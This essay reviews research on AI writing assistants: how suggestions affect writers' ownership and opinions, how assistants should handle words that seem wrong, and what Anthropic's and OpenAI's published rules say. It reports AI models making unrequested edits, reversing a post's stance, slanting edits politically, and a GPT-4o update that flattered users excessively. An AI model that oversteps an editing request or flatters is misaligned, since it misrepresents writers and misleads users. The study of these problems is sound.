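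In *Borrowed or kept?* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), one group had to submit a position and outline, then compare them with the AI's points. They adopted 32% of the AI's content without rewriting it. Another group adopted 73%, but the researchers had told them to use the output with minimal changes, so much of the gap shows only that people followed instructions. *Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) made a cleaner comparison with 60 people. Those who had to think of three ideas before using AI produced more ideas in total, had ideas less like the AI's, and felt more ownership.

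Starting without AI takes time, however. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) had 393 people write a reasoned decision based on a set of documents. Given 30 minutes, people who started without AI wrote better essays than those who had it from the beginning, but given 10 minutes, they wrote worse ones. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of teams' creative proposals, experts rated the proposals less original when teams received AI late rather than early. Requiring a first draft without AI would also be a heavy burden on someone who types with their eyes.

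### Personalized suggestions

In Zhang's experiment, suggestions in the writer's own style restored some of the lost sense of ownership. Personalizing the content of suggestions can weaken it. In *AI Personalization Paradox*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 46 people to read two opposing articles and then write an essay. For some, the AI based its suggestions only on the passages they had highlighted. Compared with people whose suggestions drew on the full articles, they highlighted more, edited the AI's text less, and felt less autonomy and ownership. The researchers think these people were highlighting to give the AI material instead of to understand the articles.

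Another approach is to restore the writer's style after an AI edit. *Small Is Enough* (2026) describes small models that rewrite an edited paragraph to bring it closer to one user's style. The evaluation relied on automatic scores and AI judges, which can't show whether the writer would recognize both the opinion and the style as their own.

### Comments and shorter suggestions

A tool can also point out a problem and leave the wording to the writer. *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) had 22 students revise essays with a chatbot and with a tool that attached short comments to particular passages. When the task was to fix grammar, word choice and style, they changed 22.5% of the document with the chatbot and 6.8% with the comments. When they revised the argument and structure, the amount of change didn't differ reliably between the two tools.

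The students felt more in control with the comments, although they rated the mental demand at 81 out of 100, compared with 52 for the chatbot. One said the comments made them "actually think about changes I wanted to apply". But the students were revising sample essays from a college admissions test, not their own writing, so the trial shows that comments keep small revisions local, but not that they preserve an author's view.

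Shorter suggestions leave more of the writing to the user. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) summarizes earlier work in which paragraph-length suggestions reduced writers' sense of ownership more than single-sentence ones did. But that sense of ownership also fell in Zhang's experiment, where suggestions were never longer than a sentence, and Agarwal's suggestions of ten words or fewer made essays more alike.

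### Marked changes, with and without a reason

Marking each change should help writers find the altered words, a problem that warnings leave unsolved. Users of *TreeWriter* (2026), a tool for long documents, said its highlighted changes made versions easier to compare. Many still accepted suggestions without looking closely, even though the tool asked them to confirm each change.

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested whether having to give a reason for each decision would make people examine AI suggestions more carefully. Students on a data science course wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1. The researchers made four of them flawed on purpose. One cited an invented theory, for instance, and another misinterpreted the possible results. All the students saw a note that AI can make mistakes. The main comparison involved 129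 students, who accepted or rejected each suggestion separately. Half also had to write a brief reason each time.

| | Decision only | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 30.8% | 15.6% |

Making separate decisions seems to have achieved little by itself. In a third group, which could accept everything with one choice, 32.3% did so, almost the same share as in the decision-only group. Writing a reason made students more selective without making them less likely to accept good advice, a better result than any of the warnings produced.

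Students still accepted four in ten of the flawed suggestions, often giving reasons as weak as "worth adding". The flaws were errors that a careful student could identify, whereas a rewrite that makes a post slightly too enthusiastic contains no such error. Few people would also write a reason for every edit to an email.

### Suggestions from several sides

If a writing assistant favors one side, one remedy is to have it offer arguments for both. The closest trial, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), had 83 people discuss a topic with a chatbot rather than write with suggestions. Of those whose chatbot always disagreed with them, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those with a balanced chatbot and 33% of those with one that reinforced their view. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it isn't clear whether 31% is low, and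 a change of opinion after hearing both sides may be a good thing.

Google judged Smart Reply's mix of positive and negative answers by clicks. None of these trials tested whether autocomplete that offers arguments for both sides would leave a writer's opinion unchanged.

Some other designs are still proposals. In Zhang's editor, accepted AI text turned from grey to black and then looked like the rest of the text. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing more clearly where words came from and adding a control for preserving the writer's voice. Lou and colleagues suggest letting a writer assign the AI a fixed role, such as a proofreader that may only correct grammar, and keeping a history of the AI's suggestions.

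### When users prefer the less faithful version

The remedy that reduced exaggeration most also made writers less likely to choose the AI's text. A company that judges its tool by how often people accept the output would see that as a failure. Röttger and colleagues conclude that developers will have little incentive to build more faithful assistants unless someone finds a way around this trade-off.

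Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar problem with chatbots that flatter their users. They instructed one version of GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers, this version was 81.9% accurate, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version. But people rated it as less respectful and less satisfying. In an email task where the AI could give feedback but not rewrite, its users' final drafts were no better than other people's, so they had no visible benefit to make up for its manner. People didn't rate the deliberately flattering versions above the ordinary one, though, so a company may gain nothing by adding flattery.

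Röttger's result may also overstate the commercial cost. Writers compared each AI paragraph with their own, but never compared an ordinary AI paragraph with a more faithful one on the same statement. They also never learned how readers had understood them, and a writer who knew that strangers had taken them for an extremist might choose differently.

Professionals have more reason to check AI-generated text. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors generally edited AI-generated scientific abstracts less than human-written ones, but those with doctorates edited the AI versions substantially more. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), writers made more than 8,000 edits to 1,057 AI-generated passages. Röttger's participants left most paragraphs untouched, but the comparison is limited because editing was the whole purpose of the 2024 task.

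Expertise may protect writers less as the tools improve. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers with postgraduate training in creative writing often came to prefer AI text once developers had trained the model on an author's complete works. These readers judged imitations of other people's prose, so they might be stricter about changes to their own.

Repeated use could make people either more careful or more trusting. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), 81 people edited AI drafts to match their personal style. Afterwards, they said they were more likely to use AI for such writing than before. Given the choice, 58 would edit a draft again and 20 would rather write alone. But they had taken part in only one session, and no reader had misunderstood them. A columnist who gets angry letters about a view they don't hold has a much better reason to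 read the next draft closely.

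## What an assistant should do when a user's words seem wrong

Most of those trials tried to stop a tool from changing words the writer was happy with. But when the words look wrong, leaving them alone can also let the writer down. An assistant can fix the apparent problem, mention it, offer an alternative or say nothing, and the best choice depends on the kind of problem.

### Ways that words can seem wrong

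| What seems wrong | Invented example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A typing slip | "teh" | A dictionary |
| A wrong word with an obvious intended one | "Please bare with me" | The rest of the sentence |
| A possible wrong word with high stakes | "Hydralazine 25 mg for itching" | The person who wrote it |
| A false statement | "Sydney is the capital of Australia" | A reference book |
| An unusual name or dialect form | "Ms Thwe says the car needs washed" | The writer, or someone from the same place |
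| A contested political term | "Scrap the death tax" | Nothing, because the term is a choice |
| A tone the writer may regret | "Your team is a disgrace" | The writer, perhaps tomorrow |

Hydralazine lowers blood pressure, while hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, relieves itching. Both are real drugs, so a spell checker would accept either name. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends writing them as hydrALAZINE and hydrOXYzine to make them easier to tell apart. If someone types an order for hydralazine to treat itching, they may have entered the wrong drug or the wrong reason. A similar mix-up killed a patient in Tennessee in 2017, when a nurse who wanted the sedative Versed typed "VE" into a drug cabinet's search box and took the first result, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles.

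A writer who makes a false statement may have chosen exactly the right words for what they believe. An assistant can confirm in a reference book that Sydney isn't Australia's capital, but it needs other evidence to know whether the sentence is a confused tourist's line in a short story. Correcting the sentence also changes what the text claims.

The name and the dialect form are correct, and look like errors only to software trained on few examples of them. "Death tax" isn't an error either, because opponents of inheritance tax use the term to make a point. The angry sentence may be exactly what its writer meant at the time.

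### Do only what was asked

The case for strict obedience is that the text belongs to the writer, who has to answer for it. A person who asks for a grammar check has told the tool to leave everything else alone. That limit is easy to enforce because any other change breaks it. The writer also knows things the software can't, for example that a rude email follows two polite ones that nobody answered. And a tool that looks for other faults will judge them by its training, which in Tsirtsis's tests consistently pushed edits towards one side of many debates.

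People seldom spell out everything they want. Suppose someone asks an assistant to shorten a letter that includes the sentence "I can make the hearing on Monday, so please find another date." They almost certainly meant "can't". A tool that only followed the instruction would return a shorter letter with the same mistake, and the court might not move the hearing.

A defender of obedience can answer that dealing with the contradiction is part of the job, because nobody who asks for a shorter letter wants one that contradicts itself. That reading is sensible, but it loses some of the clear limit that made obedience attractive, because somebody then has to decide how far the tool may go in considering the letter's purpose.

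### Leave the words alone but say what seems wrong

Copyeditors have long handled doubtful passages by writing a *query*, a question to the author, instead of making a change. An assistant asked to shorten a letter could do so, keep a doubtful "can", and ask whether the writer meant "can't". The writer then knows about the possible error and doesn't have to hunt for hidden changes. If "can" was right, the writer can ignore the question.

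Questions take up attention, and people who get too many stop reading them. Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of drug safety alerts in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. A question can also imply a judgement, as parents discovered when software underlined their children's names. A tool that asks "Are you sure?" about "death tax" but never about "unearned wealth" favours one side without changing a word. A question without a suggested spelling is also little help to a writer with dyslexia who can't find the right one.

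Supporters of querying reply that these problems come from querying badly. A good copyeditor doesn't ask about every sentence, and an assistant could save its questions for mistakes that would have consequences for the writer. It could also include the likely correction, as in "Did you mean hydroxyzine?" This answers most of the complaint about effort. The assistant's choice of questions can still be slanted, but writers are more likely to notice a slanted question than a slanted edit.

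### Propose better wording

The case for going further is that withholding suggestions can also do harm. If a tool corrects only the spelling in a clumsy job application, the employer will still judge the applicant on the clumsy wording. A tool that could have warned the sender of an angry email but didn't has also affected what the recipient reads. People with well-read friends have always been able to ask them how to phrase something, and an assistant can offer everyone else the same help. Proposed wording can benefit other people too, as when rewordings in the gun-control chats made opponents rate the conversation more highly. Many people would also support the purpose of the competence suggestions in the hiring experiment.

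The weakness of this position is that no outside standard defines "better" for tone or politics, so the tool applies the preferences of its maker or its raters. Writers often accept suggestions without much checking, and slanted suggestions can shift the opinions even of people who reject them. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance is not enough, since most of the exaggeration remained in Röttger's trial despite that instruction.

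Someone who favours proposals can reply that the writer is free to refuse them, and that colleagues and friends influence wording all the time. They can also judge a proposal by whether it serves the writer's stated aim, such as getting a refund by Friday. This works well for a job application, where nearly everyone has the same aim, but less well for an opinion piece, because the tool may not know whether the writer wants to persuade opponents or rally supporters.

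### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both developers' published rules come closest to the middle position, in which the assistant speaks up and leaves the decision to the writer.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants its Claude models to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, a user who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want radical changes, so substantive edits to the content would be too liberal. When Claude fixes one bug in a program and notices others, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them, and this guidance is just as useful for prose.

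Anthropic says that Claude can voice concerns about how a user wants something done, but should respect the user's wishes and try to do it that way. Claude should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Anthropic also writes that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe", which is a reason not to use the literal wording of a request as an excuse for an unhelpful answer. It calls moralizing disrespectful.

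These rules also let a company that builds a product on Claude restrict what the model does without giving reasons, if a legitimate business reason is plausible. An employer's writing tool might therefore correct grammar but not flag a factual error, and the employee might not know why.

OpenAI's equivalent document is its *Model Spec*. In a 2025 edition, since replaced, OpenAI instructed the assistant to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. The cases covered included a user who forgets a "not". If the next step could have serious consequences, the assistant was to ask first. It could also push back politely, like a conscientious employee, while respecting the user's final decision. OpenAI noted, however, that repeatedly asking people to confirm trivial actions could train them to approve everything. Under an earlier edition, from February 2025, an assistant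 asked to translate, annotate or reformat a text was not to change anything else about it.

The current edition of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". The new edition also makes it a default to support *human agency*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

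These two aims can conflict, and the new text uses the example of an angry email to show how to balance them. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A user might on reflection regret sending such an email, so the model can raise that possibility "when appropriate" and help the user think it over. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made. By that standard, an assistant could ask whether the user wants to send the email as written, but couldn't quietly soften it.

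The same edition limits how far an assistant may rely on what it knows about a user. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), a single request doesn't establish a lasting preference, and preferences inferred from context never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. So an assistant shouldn't assume that a user who once asked for a gentler email always wants one, and if told to "just check the grammar", it should do only that. When a case is unclear, sensitive or costly, the model should state its assumption or ask. Cornelißen gives the example of an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user if the bank details have changed, a step similar to querying a drug name.

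By default, an assistant should treat contested terms objectively. 林 (2026) explains in the Taiwanese news report *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* that models should answer questions objectively unless a user or developer explicitly asks for a particular viewpoint. They shouldn't adopt one by guessing what the user prefers. Anthropic similarly asks Claude to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones by default.

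Both defaults make sense for the model's own answers. A user who asks what inheritance tax is should get a neutral explanation. But an opinion piece is the user's own statement. Applying the same neutrality to it would remove an opinion the writer had every right to express, so a rule against bias could produce a biased edit if applied carelessly.

OpenAI has also promised, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, that it will never use system messages, the hidden instructions a model receives, to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. This would rule out a secret instruction to replace "death tax" in ChatGPT. But the promise doesn't cover products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, or bias that nobody intended.

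On 18 August 2026, OpenAI clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). A false claim in a draft calls for different treatment from a false premise in a question. An assistant that answers a question based on a false premise may itself mislead the user. When it corrects the punctuation in a draft that contains a false claim, the claim is still the writer's, and a short note pointing out the error is usually enough.

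### How copyeditors, Wikipedia and journals draw the line

Copyeditors and their clients usually agree on a level of editing before work starts. Amy Einsohn's *The Copyeditor's Handbook*, a standard guide, describes three levels. In a light edit, the copyeditor corrects only indisputable errors and queries statements that seem incorrect. In a heavy edit, the copyeditor may also rewrite text and correct facts. The author then reviews the changes and can write "stet" ("let it stand") to restore the original.

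Even in a quotation, *The Chicago Manual of Style* lets an editor fix an obvious typing error without comment if the source is a modern publication. For older works and manuscripts, it generally advises keeping unusual spellings, because they may be part of what the reader wants to see.

Users rarely agree with an assistant on a level of editing, and they may not know that such levels exist. The request "fix this" could mean a light edit or a heavy one. This helps explain why Karpo and Chernodub's models made so many unnecessary changes when given only a plain instruction. A menu with "errors only" and "errors and style" would let users choose the level, which is the most useful part of the copyeditor's arrangement, but the model would have to keep to the choice.

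English Wikipedia tightened its guideline on language models in March 2026. Editors may not use the models to write or rewrite articles. They may use them to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing, as long as they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. The guideline warns that a model may go beyond the request and change the meaning, so that the cited sources no longer support the text. Even changing a verb to a more confident one can introduce a factual error.

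Journals are more permissive. Springer Nature doesn't require authors to declare AI help with copyediting. Its definition of copyediting includes removing "errors in grammar, spelling, punctuation and tone". Authors must agree that the edits reflect their original work. Elsevier exempts basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation, but asks authors to declare wider use of AI in preparing a manuscript.

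Under Springer Nature's wording, tone can contain errors, just as spelling can. That is defensible for a scientific paper, where a sneer at a rival team would look out of place, but it would be a poor rule for an opinion column. The EU's exemption for "standard editing" is narrower on this point because it doesn't cover edits that materially change the style.

The rules at Wikipedia and the journals cover which uses of AI a writer may make or must disclose, and they leave the writer responsible for the result. An assistant has to decide what to do about a word that seems wrong, and only the copyeditor's practice covers that decision.

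### A rule for silent changes

Some changes are so safe that asking would be a nuisance. A simple rule can illustrate where the line might fall, although the numbers below are invented. A tool should change a word silently only if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

Here *p* is the probability that the word is an error, *B* is the benefit of fixing it, and *H* is the harm of changing a correct word. The rule assumes that whenever the word is an error, the tool's replacement is right.

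For "definately", suppose *p* is 0.999, with the remaining 0.001 covering writers who typed it on purpose, perhaps to quote a misspelling. If a correction has a benefit of 2 and a spoiled quotation has a harm of 20, the left side is about 2 and the right side is 0.02, so the rule permits a silent correction. If the tool might pick "defiantly" instead, *p* should be lower, because it is the probability that the replacement is the intended word.

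An order might read only "Hydralazine 25 mg". Nearly everyone who types that means it, so *p* might be 0.005. A mistake in either direction could be disastrous, so let both *B* and *H* be 10,000. The left side is then 50 and the right side 9,950, so the tool should leave the order alone.

With "for itching" added, *p* might rise to 0.95. The comparison is then 9,500 against 500, so the rule allows the tool to switch the drug without telling anyone. That is alarming, because the tool would replace a correct drug name with a wrong one in one case in 20.

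The arithmetic goes wrong because the rule compares a silent change only with doing nothing. Asking is also possible. Suppose that a question costs the writer 1 on the same scale, and that the writer reads it and answers correctly. The expected costs are then:

| Text | Leave it | Change it silently | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| "definately" | 2 | 0.02 | 1 |
| "Hydralazine 25 mg for itching" | 9,500 | 500 | 1 |
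| "Hydralazine 25 mg" | 50 | 9,950 | 1 |

A silent correction is still best for "definately", and a question is best for the order that mentions itching. But by the table, a question is also best for every plain order for hydralazine, although 199 out of 200 are right. Clinicians who saw that question all day would soon dismiss it unread, and it would no longer protect anyone. The harm from asking depends on how many other questions the tool asks, so it can't be calculated from a single word.

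### Why the rule fails for contested terms

The rule needs a probability of error, *p*, but a writer who types "death tax" has made no error, because that is the term they meant. Setting *p* to zero would mean leaving the term alone, which seems right. But a tool that estimates *p* from how other people write may get a high number, because "inheritance tax" is more common in official documents and news reports. The same kind of estimate led a tool to change Ms Thwe's name. In her case the estimate was at least about a fact, what she had meant to type, whereas here it would measure only how far the writer departs from the usual phrase.

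The other two numbers are no easier to fill in. A supporter of the tax may see the neutral term as a benefit to readers, while an opponent sees it as a loss of the argument. Anyone who chooses values for *B* and *H* has already taken a position on the wording, and the formula makes that position look like a calculation.

Organizations can set a standard where none existed. In 2013 the Associated Press told its journalists to stop describing people as "illegal immigrants". Plenty of people disagreed with the decision, but they could find out who had made it. An editor there who changes the phrase is applying a published rule to writers who work under it. A general-purpose assistant's users haven't agreed to any such rule, and the assistant shouldn't behave as if they had.

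### A grammar check of an opinion piece

Suppose a user asks an assistant to check the grammar of this sentence from a newspaper column: "The death tax punish families who has already paid tax on every penny they own."

An obedient assistant changes "punish" to "punishes" and "has" to "have". One that asks about wording makes the same corrections and might add that some readers will see "death tax" as partisan. One that proposes better wording might offer "Inheritance tax places a burden on families who have already paid tax on their assets." That version is grammatical and calmer, but it loses much of the writer's case because it removes both "death tax" and the equally loaded "punishes".

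The obedient assistant handles "death tax" best. People who write political columns usually know what their terms imply, so this writer is unlikely to learn anything from a query about the phrase. A query would be more useful if the user had said the column was for readers who support the tax, or if the phrase had appeared in a school's neutral information leaflet.

The sentence has another problem, which a strictly obedient assistant would miss. "Every penny" is probably false for many families. In Britain, for example, the rise in value of a family's main home is usually free of capital gains tax, so part of an estate may never have been taxed. A one-line note would help the writer, because an opponent could use the mistake against them. The writer might still keep the phrase as an exaggeration that readers will recognize.

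Notes about facts can also be slanted, if the assistant checks one side's claims more strictly than the other's. To find out, a tester can give it a column with the opposite view and a similar exaggeration, such as "Heirs never lifted a finger for any of it." If the assistant comments on only one of the two exaggerations, its notes favour one side even if each note is accurate.

### A grammar check of an angry email

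Another user asks for a grammar check of an email to a housing association: "Your team have ignored me for three weeks and its a disgrace. If the heating isn't fixed by Friday I'm going to the ombudsman."

The only clear error is the missing apostrophe in "its". "Your team have" is normal in British English, although an American grammar checker may flag it. An assistant that follows its instructions therefore adds only the apostrophe.

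A gentler version might read, "I'd be grateful for an update on my heating when you have a moment." It drops the three weeks, the deadline and the threat to complain, which are the parts most likely to get the heating fixed. An assistant that offered this unprompted would be confusing politeness with the user's interests. If the user asked how to make the email more effective, the assistant could reasonably suggest cutting "and it's a disgrace", since the facts are strong enough without it.

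The choice between staying silent and asking is closer. Tone differs from a contested term because the writer may disagree tomorrow with what they wrote today, so the assistant has something to predict. An email is also hard to take back, and a tone check like the one in the brain injury trial could prompt the user to reconsider before sending it. OpenAI's new passage would allow a brief question here, but "when appropriate" leaves the model to decide when to ask. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. An angry email is an easy case if the user is insulting their boss at midnight, but a much harder one if the user has had no heating for three weeks and has good reason to be angry.

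For this email, saying nothing about the tone seems best. The complaint is specific, the threat is lawful and the user asked about grammar. If the same email called a named employee a thief, a short warning would be worth the interruption, because that accusation can have legal consequences for the sender. Whether to comment also matters more if the assistant is going to send the email itself. The 2025 Model Spec listed sending emails among the side effects that an assistant should control, and a pause before sending delays the user very little.

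### Whether assistants follow such rules

Cornelißen reports OpenAI's acknowledgement that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025) compared 16 models from six developers with the developers' own published rules and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. It used the developers' models as judges, which makes large tests practical, but a judge may miss faults that it shares with the model under test. *SpecEval* also describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although OpenAI's rules explicitly discouraged this. An assistant that flatters its users is unlikely to tell them that a claim in their column is false.

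*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own tests for measuring how well models follow the Spec. Like *SpecEval*, they cover behaviour in general and don't focus on editing.

The editing experiments give more specific evidence that models don't always do only what they are asked. Karpo and Chernodub's models often made needless changes when asked only to fix errors, though better instructions helped a great deal. Tsirtsis's models, which were mostly small, sometimes reversed a post's position despite instructions to keep its meaning.

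Those experiments scored the edited text, so they can't show whether a model would have asked a good question about it. Testing that would require texts containing every kind of apparent error, and writers available to say what they meant. The test should count silent changes, useful queries and needless queries separately, since a model could otherwise score well by asking about everything. For contested terms, researchers would need to pair each text with one that argues the other side in equally loaded words, then check whether the assistant leaves both alone.
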